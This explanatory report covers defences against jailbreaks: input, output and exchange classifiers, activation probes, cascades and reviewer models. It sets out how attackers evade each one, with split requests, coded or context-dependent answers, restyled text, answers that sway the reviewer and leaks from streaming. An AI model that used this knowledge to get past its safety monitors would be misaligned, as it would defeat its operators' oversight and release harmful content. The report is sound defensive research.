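# Jailbreaks that evade output verifiers, and the weaknesses of verify-then-regenerate pipelines

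## What an output verifier does and what can follow a rejection

Companies that offer chatbots train the underlying language models to decline harmful requests, such as for help making a chemical weapon. That training holds up poorly against people who set out to defeat it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a model that relied on its training alone against 5,681 prepared attacks about chemical weapons, and it blocked 14%. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, had first discarded any attack that failed even against a model without safety training, so the figure describes workable attacks, not hostile prompts in general. When they added automated checks on the prompt and the answer, the system blocked more than 95%.

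An output verifier is any automated check on a model's answer that runs before or while the service releases it. If an answer fails, the service can either stop there or produce another answer and check that one too, a step known as regeneration.

Checking an answer and revising it after a rejection have separate origins. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, released a language model trained to label both users' requests and chatbots' replies. Before then, the ready-made tools available to developers were designed to moderate online posts, and they did not distinguish between a person seeking information and a machine supplying it. Revision came a year earlier, when Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had a model repeatedly criticise its own answer against a written principle and rewrite it. They used the revisions as training data, so a bad one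 produced only one poor training example. In a live service, a bad revision can reach the user.

### The hostile user and the hostile document

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, crafted to get past a model's safeguards and obtain content the operator forbids. The definitions that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected from earlier research in *Guardians and Offenders* all include both the crafted prompt and the safeguard it gets around. A universal jailbreak is one strategy that defeats the safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues focus on this kind because a person without expertise who is trying to carry out a long technical process needs detailed, correct answers to many questions in a row and cannot check them.

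Hostile text can also reach a model through prompt injection, in which it is hidden from the user inside a file or web page that the model processes. Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, a guide to its cloud AI service, lists two separate filters: one for jailbreak attempts by users, which is on by default, and one for malicious instructions that third parties plant in documents, which is off by default. The two attacks differ in who wants the bad answer, and this affects what an output verifier has to detect. A jailbreaking user wants the forbidden text and will put up with an odd format to get it. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the harmful answer may look ordinary, such as a recommendation that the document's author paid for. A verifier trained to detect weapons instructions would not catch such an answer.

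### One request through the pipeline

A network administrator asks a chatbot how a certain computer worm spreads, because she has to clean it off forty machines. The service may screen her prompt first. The model then produces a draft, which is an answer the verifier has not yet passed. The verifier scores the draft, and the service releases or rejects it depending on which side of a threshold set by the operator the score falls.

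The verifier is usually a language model. It can be a classifier, which is trained to score text as allowed or disallowed, or a reviewer model, which is a general language model that the operator has prompted to judge an answer. Llama Guard is a classifier. It takes a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the model's. Its output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and if the text is unsafe, it then lists the categories violated. Inan and colleagues explain that the probability of that first word serves as the score.

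Verifiers also differ in how much of the conversation they receive. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier receives only the answer, while an exchange classifier also receives the conversation that led to it.

### Checking a finished answer or a running one

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and most chat services show the text as it appears. A verifier that needs the complete answer fits badly with this. Either the service holds everything back until the last token, and the user waits, or it shows the text at once and withdraws it after a bad verdict, by which time the user has read it. (A check on the prompt has no such problem, since it can run while the model is still writing.)

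The alternative is to check the answer as it streams, but repeatedly running an ordinary classifier on the growing text works badly. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) found that a classifier with seven billion parameters wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless answers when it processed them whole, and about 37% when it processed them as fragments. They attribute the increase to the mismatch between training on complete texts and judging incomplete ones. Each new token also gives the classifier another chance to err.

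Their remedy was a monitor trained on labels for individual tokens as well as for whole answers. The version of the same size wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless answers and caught 97% of harmful ones, on average after reading only 18% of the text. These results are good, but the test answers came from existing collections and from a model without safeguards, not from people trying to beat the monitor. Sharma and colleagues use a related method. At every token, their classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the service cuts the stream when the estimate crosses the threshold.

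The AWS guide *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes that let operators choose when to scan streamed text. In the default synchronous mode, the service holds each chunk until the scan is complete. In the asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background. This avoids the delay, but users may receive inappropriate text before the block takes effect.

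A service can also accidentally keep releasing output after its verifier has flagged the content. In Sharma and colleagues' attack trials, the classifier flagged one participant's content, but a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens. As a result, the participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak.

### What can follow a rejection

The verifier could mistakenly reject the draft written for the network administrator. Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback* warns that harmless cybersecurity work can trigger the company's classifiers.

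The service can refuse, which gives an attacker the least to work with but gives the administrator at most a reason and the chance to rephrase. A refusal may also affect later answers. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or reword the offending turn, or to clear the conversation, because otherwise further refusals follow. An honest user in the middle of a long task can then lose the context built up so far.

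Sampling again from the same prompt may spare the user a refusal. Language models choose each token partly at random, so a second draft will differ in its wording. If the first draft was rejected over an unlucky phrase, the user may get a clean answer a few seconds later without learning that anything went wrong. How often this works is less clear. According to Anthropic, sending a refused request to the same model again usually brings another refusal. However, Anthropic's classifiers can act before the model has produced any output, so its report covers rejected requests as well as rejected answers. Second drafts might pass more often in a service that checks only answers.

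A third option is to have the model revise the draft using the verifier's comments, which requires a verifier that produces them. A score alone doesn't indicate what to change, and a list of violated categories helps only a little, but a reviewer model can explain the objection. The administrator keeps most of her answer and loses the passage that caused the rejection, which is a problem only if she needed that passage. Bai and colleagues found that repeated rounds of criticism and revision made answers progressively less harmful.

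Finally, the service can pass the request to a fallback model, which is usually less capable, as Anthropic does for several of its Claude models. The administrator then gets an answer to the question she asked, though probably a weaker one. Operators can also combine these options, for instance by allowing one new draft and refusing if that is also rejected.

### Misses and false alarms

How generous a service should be after a rejection depends on which users the rejections affect. The invented counts below describe 100,000 drafts, 200 of them harmful.

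| | Verifier rejects | Verifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful drafts | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless drafts | 998 | 98,802 | 99,800 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful drafts that the verifier passes, here 10 out of 200, or 5%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless drafts that it rejects, here 998 out of 99,800, or 1%. Although both rates are low, 998 of the 1,188 rejected drafts (84%) were harmless, because harmless drafts are so much more common. On traffic like this, most people who meet a rejection are honest, which is the commercial case for giving them another answer, but an attacker who is rejected gets another answer too.

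A stricter threshold rejects more drafts, both harmful and harmless, so misses fall and false alarms rise. Some operators let customers choose the threshold. Microsoft, for example, grades content as safe, low, medium or high in severity and blocks medium and high by default, but customers can choose to block low as well, or only high.

Li and colleagues measured this trade-off with a monitor that stops an answer once it has flagged a set number of tokens. Raising that number makes the monitor more lenient. Over the range they tried, the share of harmful answers it caught fell from about 99% to 91%, while the share of stopped answers that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%. About 44% of the answers in their data were harmful, so these figures imply that the false alarm rate fell from roughly 15% to 1.5%. Harmful answers are far rarer in real traffic. On the traffic in the table above,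 the lenient setting would stop about 1,500 harmless answers along with 182 harmful ones.

Sharma and colleagues set fixed caps on false alarms, tried many combinations of thresholds, and kept the one that caught the most attacks within those caps. One cap allowed at most half a percentage point of extra refusals on a public collection of longer conversations. Their first system, which they had tuned for robustness, would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. A later one added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

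The thresholds account for only part of that improvement, since the team had also broadened its description of permitted content and made its training data more varied. The later system covered only chemical weapons. The evidence for the milder system comes from automated tests, whereas human attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the strict one.

### What the attacker needs, and has

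To succeed, an attacker needs two things to happen together: the model must produce harmful content, and the verifier must pass it. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, state the goal this way for a defence that screens prompts, and it carries over to a check on answers. For a single draft,

P(success) = P(the model produces a harmful draft) × P(the verifier passes that draft).

If a prompt yields a harmful draft half the time, and the verifier misses 4% of those drafts, one attempt succeeds 2% of the time. The relevant miss rate is the one on the attacker's own drafts, which can be far higher than the rate on a test set because the attacker chooses the prompt and may design it with the verifier in mind. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack, and a miss rate measured without one is a poor estimate of the miss rate against a determined attacker.

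A draft disguised well enough to pass the verifier may no longer contain much useful information. In the trials by Sharma and colleagues, none of the 113 jailbreaks that participants reported drew answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. The researchers thought that many of the higher-scoring answers were padded and less helpful than their scores suggested. These results came from the strict system, though, and a verifier that passes more legitimate answers is also easier to evade.

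Yin and colleagues assume an attacker who can submit any text and see the resulting answer or refusal, but who has no access to the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or to the inner workings of the defence. Anyone with an account has roughly this level of access, and can try many prompts and learn from each refusal. Some refusals include useful details, such as the policy area that the request touched, which Anthropic returns. Participants in the trials by Sharma and colleagues had somewhat more information, because the researchers described the system's architecture to them and told them which of their submitted answers had counted as successes.

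Yin and colleagues also assume that no part of an answer reaches the attacker before the verdict. This assumption doesn't hold if the operator streams answers in the asynchronous mode that AWS describes, where the verdict determines only how much of a harmful answer the attacker receives.

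## What a trained classifier reads, and what it misses

An operator can train a classifier on the answer alone, the whole exchange, or the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token. Anthropic has built all three kinds to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and has paid outsiders to attack them. Much of the public evidence therefore comes from Anthropic testing its own systems.

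### Separate checks on the prompt and the answer

The system that Sharma and colleagues described in 2025 starts from a constitution, a list of rules that sort content into allowed and forbidden categories. For example, the rules for chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests in every category, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them. The team expanded this material with translations, paraphrases and versions in the style of known jailbreaks. To reduce false alarms, they also added harmless requests from contractors.

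Because the examples are synthetic, the operator can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new data, without waiting for real attacks. But the classifier learns only from disguises that its makers described or their models happened to generate.

Sharma and colleagues used this data to train their output classifier, which receives only the answer, and an input classifier, which scores the whole prompt before the model answers. Together, the classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%, including on harmless conversations. The 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals was not statistically significant, and in the sample of 5,000 conversations it amounted to only 19 refusals.

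In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public test of a version that guarded against chemical-weapons questions. The 339 people who got past at least one of the test's eight questions spent roughly 3,700 hours trying. Nobody cleared all eight in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Conditions favoured the attackers, because an automatic grader scored each answer for them and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Several of the successful strategies disguised the answer so that the output classifier missed it.

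### Harmless halves of a harmful exchange

Further testing showed why disguises worked. In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported two weaknesses in the separate classifiers.

An input classifier can miss a split request, in which the attacker divides a forbidden question among parts of a prompt that are harmless on their own and relies on the model to combine them. The classifier scores the prompt before the model has combined the parts, so the question doesn't yet appear anywhere as continuous text.

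The other is the answer whose meaning depends on the prompt. Ordinary conversation is full of these. "Use twice as much of the second one" could concern flour or something much worse, and a reader needs the earlier list to know which. An attacker can arrange for a whole answer to work this way, and an output classifier that never receives the prompt then has nothing to object to. (Many disguises are easier to deal with, because a classifier can interpret them from the answer alone.)

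The 2025 design did allow for this problem. Sharma and colleagues had trained the input classifier to block prompts that tried to set up a private code, so that the output classifier would not have to deal with coded answers. But this makes the second check depend on the first. The chance of getting past both is

P(passes both) = P(passes the input check) × P(passes the output check, given that it passed the input check).

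Suppose the input classifier and the output classifier each miss 5% of attacks. If their misses were independent, only 0.25% of attacks would get past both. But an attacker who conceals the code from the input classifier also makes the answer unreadable to the output classifier. The output classifier can then miss nearly every attack that the input classifier missed, so the combined miss rate can be close to 5%.

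### What a disguise costs the attacker

A model that has to decode a scrambled request and disguise its reply makes more mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but its score fell to 32.3% under one attack that combined a split request with a disguised answer, and to 49% under another.

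Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first attack eliminated about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second eliminated about half.

Errors also accumulate over a long task. If a project needed eight correct answers of this difficulty, and mistakes were independent, the undisguised model would get all eight right about 9% of the time. Under the milder attack, the figure would be 0.3%. Real projects are less simple, but the calculation shows why a degraded model is unreliable for someone who cannot check its answers. The degradation matters less to an expert who can spot the mistakes.

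This penalty is not a reliable defence. It differed by almost 17 points between the two attacks, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers can find others with a smaller penalty. The test also didn't measure the penalty for answers whose meaning depends on the prompt, since neither attack used them. That penalty could be smaller, because plain sentences with altered meanings may be easier for a model to write than scrambled text.

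### Reading the prompt and answer together

An exchange classifier closes the gap left by checking the prompt and the response separately. It first scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier does. As the model writes, it scores the new tokens in small batches, in the context of everything that came before. The service can store the computation done on the prompt so the classifier doesn't have to repeat it for every batch.

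The additional context helps with both weaknesses. A code is easier to recognise alongside the prompt that established it. A split request may go undetected in the prompt, but the model usually has to reassemble it to answer, and the result often resembles the coded text that Cunningham and colleagues had trained their input classifiers to block. They ran their input classifier on the whole exchange without any special training for the new role.

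The separate classifiers and the exchange classifier were both set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and attackers were offered bounties for getting answers to eight weapons-related questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to at least six of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, so the rate per query fell by slightly more than half. Four of the 13 produced answers to all eight questions, and the attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Only one attack on the exchange classifier produced all eight answers, and it took 100 hours.

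It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from the added context. The exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4, while the separate classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the comparison much, because the earlier work had found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. But the older system checked answers with a small internal model, while the exchange classifier was a version of the larger Claude Haiku 3.5, which is why it needed about 50% more compute. A larger model might have caught more disguised answers even without seeing the prompt.

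The counts are also small. If the two systems were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about one time in four by chance. Even a perfect classifier cannot judge some answers without the prompt, and that is at least as strong a reason to read the whole exchange as this result is.

### A cheap classifier in front of an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computation. A cascade screens every exchange with a small classifier and sends only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small classifier can have a high false-alarm rate, because a false alarm at this stage uses some extra computation but doesn't trigger a refusal.

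The arrangement has a price in misses. A harmful exchange gets through if either classifier passes it:

miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂,

where m₁ is the miss rate of the small classifier and m₂ is the miss rate of the large one on the harmful exchanges it receives. If the small classifier misses 1% and the large one 5%, the cascade misses about 6%. If the small one misses 20%, the cascade misses 24%, and improving the large classifier cannot bring that below 20%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal collections.

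In the cascade, the first classifier was about a third of the size of the second and used about a third of the computation. It escalated roughly 10% of traffic to the second. The whole cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from updating and better optimising the second classifier, which would have cut computation threefold by itself.

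Attackers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. They needed 33 hours on average, less than against the exchange classifier. Between the two tests, the team raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants practice questions with the grading criteria. These changes should have made attackers more effective, so the cascade may be somewhat stronger than the exchange classifier despite the similar rates.

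No participant in the bounty found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that drew detailed answers to every question. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that expert attackers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that ends without a universal jailbreak therefore shows that its participants didn't find one in the time they spent, and a better-equipped attacker may still succeed.

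### Reading the model's activations

In the cascade, the first classifier accounted for about 77% of the compute because it processed every exchange. A linear probe does the same job with almost no extra compute by reusing activations the model has already produced.

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. With aₜ for the activations at token t, w for the weights and b for the constant, the score is

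zₜ = w · aₜ + b,

and the probability that the exchange is harmful is

pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of −4 becomes about 0.02.

Since the service stops the answer as soon as the probability crosses the threshold, one odd token could end a harmless reply. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained the probe on the average score of the last M tokens:

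z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M, with M = 16.

Suppose fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores 8. On its own, the high score corresponds to a probability above 99.9%. The average of all sixteen is −3.25, or about 4%, so the answer continues. A harmful passage raises the scores of many neighbouring tokens, which raises the average. Windows much longer than 16 tokens made the probe worse. In live use, the team replaced the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

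Training posed another problem. The labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score an answer before it is complete. Two answers might share a harmless opening and differ only later, when one of them turns to weapons. Ordinary training would treat the shared opening as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and push its score towards 50%. The team's solution was to give each token a weight in the training error,

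weightₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(z̄ₛ/τ),

where the sum runs over all the scored tokens and τ, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. A token with an average score of 2 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. The harmless opening hardly affects the error, so the probe can give it a low score without penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer counts heavily, which suits a system where one flag ends the reply.

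The team estimates that a probe using every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attackers, none of whom had contributed to its training data. It caught more attacks than the cascade's small classifier and almost as many as the large one. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded when the probe used all layers, and more succeeded when it used fewer. But these attackers had not been trying to fool a probe. The team also counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point, even near the end, when a streaming service might already have released much of the harmful text.

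The probe was also more likely than the separate classifiers to flag harmless scientific requests. Used alone, it would have annoyed the chemists and biologists who have the most reason to make such requests. It does less harm as the first stage of a cascade, because a second classifier can clear the requests it wrongly flags.

Long conversations are another difficulty. The tests on recorded attacks cut off every exchange at 20,000 tokens. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which tested probes for detecting misuse in cybersecurity, found that existing designs performed poorly when inputs went from short to long. New designs handled the length, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle other changes, such as conversations with many turns. Google now runs probes on its Gemini models, and it got the best accuracy for the cost by pairing them with a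 reviewer model.

A probe also requires access to the model's activations. The company that runs the model has this access, as does anyone running an open model on their own machines. A business that rents a closed model over the internet normally receives only text, so it must rely on a text classifier or on whatever the provider has built in. A probe is trained on one model's activations, so a new model needs a new probe.

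### Combining the probe with a text classifier

Averaging the probe's score with the large classifier's caught more attacks than either did alone, and more than averaging the scores of two text classifiers. On the recorded attacks, the scores of the probe and the large classifier were less correlated than those of the two text classifiers. An attack that got past the large classifier was therefore less likely to also get past the probe than a second text classifier.

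Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* offers the explanation that an attacker can control what the model writes but has a much harder time controlling its internal representations. This is plausible, but the correlation doesn't establish it, because two detectors that process different data tend to make different mistakes even if each is easy to fool.

The final system of Cunningham and colleagues runs a probe on all traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It decides those cases with a weighted sum:

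final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The team tested the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026. Of every 100,000 queries, the probe escalated about 5,500 and the system flagged 50 for refusal. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to compute for traffic to the larger Claude Opus 4.

In the bounty, participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak that drew out answers to all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. The table shows the results for the four systems, with compute scaled so that the separate classifiers equal 100.

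| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative compute | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly uses less compute, but its robustness ranking is less certain. Attackers found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, and at the cascade's rate they would have found one or two. The final system may therefore be no harder to break than the cascade, which outside experts did break. The three systems that use the whole exchange had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the separate classifiers, chance would produce a result at least this good about one time in twenty.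 Since the later attackers also had more help, this is reasonable support for reading the whole exchange.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38% in 2025. But the team's rebuilt version of the original design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that is about a third. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the exchange classifier or the cascade did, so the benefit of the probe was that it reduced the compute needed.

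### What has come to light since January 2026

In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers.

Anthropic's own testing also casts doubt on how much a human bounty can establish. In October 2026 Anthropic reported a comparison between an automated testing system and the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three classifier generations, the automated system beat the best human entry in 23 and equalled it in one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the people took weeks or months. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that participants in one biology bounty worked for 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe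 jailbreak for only one of the eight questions. These results suggest that 1,736 hours of human effort can leave serious weaknesses undiscovered. They don't show that the January system has a universal jailbreak, because beating the best entry on each question is easier than finding one strategy that works on all of them.

A classifier also misses anything the operator fails to send through it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, a gap that testing the classifiers themselves would not have revealed.

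The low refusal rate also does not carry over to every model and subject. Anthropic released its more capable Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons, and that sophisticated attackers present dangerous tasks as ordinary research. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate safety margin, in which the classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, accepting that more honest users would get refusals.

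Such a margin is still necessary when the classifier has more to read. An exchange classifier can recover a request that an attacker has split up or put into code. But if a vaccine researcher and someone posing as one write the same words and receive the same answer, the classifier can't distinguish them from the exchange, and the operator must choose between serving both and serving neither.

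## Language models used as reviewers

A reviewer model needs only a page of instructions on what the service forbids, while a trained classifier needs labelled examples and a team that can train it. A reviewer model therefore suits a business that rents a closed model and has rules that no ready-made classifier covers.

### A model that examines its own answer

*LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early version of this check. The method puts a finished answer into a fixed question about whether the text is harmful, and a language model replies yes or no. This reviewer can be a second copy of the model that wrote the answer. It never sees the user's prompt, so a trick in the prompt can affect it only through the answer. But unlike an exchange classifier, it also lacks the context that some answers depend on.

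The team collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and had each model review both sets. With the question placed after the answer, each model caught 98% of its own harmful answers and all of the other model's. Llama 2 wrongly flagged 9% of its own harmless answers with this order, but 42% when the question came first, including one about opening a spreadsheet. Operators therefore need to test the exact prompt they will deploy, since a change that looks trivial can multiply the false alarms.

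The service also has to turn the reviewer's reply into a decision. Llama 2 sometimes didn't follow the requested format, and the researchers sorted its replies by hand. A live service can instead restrict the reviewer's output to the permitted verdicts, or use the probability of the verdict word as a score, as Llama Guard does. Any reply the software still can't read should count as a rejection, because otherwise an attacker could get a draft released by making the reviewer's reply unreadable.

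### Later tests of self-review

Fifty answers are too few to support Phute and colleagues' conclusion that their check reduced attack success to virtually zero. A reviewer that catches all 50 could still have a true miss rate of about 6%. For Llama 2, the team also picked out explicitly harmful answers by hand, and nobody tried to fool the reviewer.

*Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) notes the lack of thorough testing on attacked inputs and reports experiments in which self-review remained accurate on attacked text that defeated Llama Guard. However, there were also attacks on the reviewer itself.

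Self-review had mixed results in *SafeInt* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared it with the paper's own defence. The researchers used six kinds of attack on each of 50 harmful requests. Against Vicuna, an open model with relatively weak safeguards, 202 of the 300 attacks succeeded without a defence, and 56 (19%) still succeeded with self-review. Against Llama 2, the number fell from 38 to 3. A more carefully written review prompt might have done better, since researchers promoting their own method have little reason to optimise a rival one.

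### Blind spots shared by generator and reviewer

The Vicuna result suggests that a model that is easy to fool may also be a poor judge of the answers it was fooled into giving. Models from one family learn from similar data by similar methods, so a disguise that hides the harm from the generator may hide it from the reviewer too. The miss rate that matters is therefore

P(the reviewer passes the draft | the attack fooled the generator).

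A reviewer might miss 5% of harmful answers in general and 30% of the ones that its sibling was tricked into writing.

The overlap is only partial, however, because models often recognise harm and answer anyway. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, asked general models to classify requests as harmful or harmless, and separately recorded whether the models answered them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the requests it classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. In such cases, a second copy of the same model could stop the answer simply because the service asks it directly about harm. The test covered only requests, and a model may be better or worse at recognising harm in an answer.

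Using a reviewer from a different developer should reduce the overlap. The direct evidence is slight. In the test by Phute and colleagues, each model missed one of its own 50 harmful answers and none of the other's. An operator can get better evidence by running candidate reviewers on recorded attacks that fooled the generator. Changing the reviewer can also affect honest users. Llama 2 wrongly flagged 38% of GPT-3.5's harmless answers, against 9% of its own, so an operator needs to measure false alarms for each new pairing.

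### Answers that influence the reviewer

A reviewer model receives the operator's instructions and the draft as one sequence of text, and nothing in the model firmly separates the two. Language in the draft can therefore change the verdict, such as a claim that the content serves a legitimate purpose. An attacker can introduce such language indirectly, by influencing what the generator writes. Classifiers built from language models have a similar problem, although their training narrows the task to scoring text.

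The operator can mark where the draft begins and ends, and instruct the reviewer to treat everything between the marks as material to judge. This may help, but the draft can include text that contradicts the instruction. Limits enforced by ordinary software are firmer. The service can accept only a fixed set of verdicts and give the reviewer no access to tools, so that the worst a manipulated reviewer can do is pass one bad draft. The operator can also give separate reviewers different questions, so that the same text has to mislead all of them.

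### Verdicts that change with style

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning can also change a reviewer's verdict. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) measured the error rates of four safety judges on 100 answers, half of them harmful, before and after a model rewrote the answers in a different style. The table gives the results for the style that caused the largest changes.

| Judge | Miss rate, original | Miss rate, restyled | False alarm rate, original | False alarm rate, restyled |
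|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

For three of the judges, misses rose and false alarms fell, much as they would with a looser threshold. The fourth, Llama Guard 3, became slightly stricter. The samples are small, and WildGuard's increase in misses is only five answers. All four judges were trained for safety work, so the results are weak evidence of how far a reviewer that was only prompted would shift.

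An operator can measure this weakness by having the reviewer judge the same content in several styles, and then set the threshold for the style on which it performs worst. Phute and colleagues suggested summarising an answer before judging it, which would remove much of the style, but they had not tried it. A summary might also leave out the harmful detail, and the model that writes it is still exposed to the original answer.

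### Separate checks on intent and harm

*Verifying Intent and Harm* (Thota, Lei and colleagues, 2026) divides the review among three copies of one model, Gemini 3 Flash, each with its own instructions. One copy assesses what the user is trying to obtain. Another assesses whether the answer would enable harm, with instructions to weigh how usable the content is instead of reacting to keywords. Both receive the prompt and the answer and write a first assessment independently. They then read each other's assessments and revise their own. The third copy reads the whole discussion and decides.

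Reviewing the prompt and the answer separately is meant for cases where one seems harmful and the other doesn't. A request for a sample phishing email may describe staff training, while the answer is a working phishing email. A request for a translation looks harmless, but the document could be a bomb-making guide. Conversely, an answer about malware may contain alarming terms and still be ordinary security analysis.

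The researchers tested the system on 18 datasets covering jailbreaks, prompt injection, phishing, malicious code and other harmful content. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that the system flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The full system's average F1 was 0.95, against 0.90 for the strongest existing defence that applied to each dataset. A single reviewer built on the same model and told to reason before deciding scored 0.87. On average, 4.1% of attacks got past the full system and 12.8% got past the single reviewer. The false alarm rate on sensitive but harmless requests was 6% with the full system and 12% with the single reviewer. Those requests came from collections designed to provoke false alarms, so the rate on ordinary traffic would probably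 be much lower.

Thota and colleagues then ran an adaptive test. They assumed an attacker who knows that the system checks intent and harm separately but doesn't know the instructions for either check. A model from another family rewrote harmful requests to appear legitimate while keeping the same aim, which produced 8,413 prompts. A separate model checked that each rewrite preserved the aim, and its verdicts matched human auditors' on 91.7% of a sample of 1,000.

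Attack success rose from 4.1% to 7.3% for the full system, and from 12.8% to 21.9% for the single reviewer. Both rates grew by a factor of between 1.7 and 1.8, so the researchers' description of the full system as degrading more gracefully holds only in percentage points. Dividing the review made attacks less likely to succeed, but it did little to reduce the proportional increase from disguising them. When the rewrites also included justifications aimed at the final decision, success reached 8.9% for the full system and 24.1% for the single reviewer.

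The paper also compares simpler arrangements of the same reviewers. The table shows how often the adaptive attacks succeeded against each arrangement, and each arrangement's false alarm rate on sensitive but harmless requests.

| Arrangement | Adaptive attack success | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Intent check alone | 28.6% | 10.8% |
| Harm check alone | 16.4% | 17.2% |
| Reject if either check objects | 9.6% | 22.1% |
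| Both checks, one round, then a final decision | 11.2% | 7.8% |
| Both checks, two rounds, then a final decision | 7.3% | 6.2% |

Rejecting a draft whenever either check flags it gives most of the full system's protection without a third reviewer, but it rejects more than three times as many harmless requests. The discussion and final decision are therefore most useful to a service with many legitimate users in sensitive fields.

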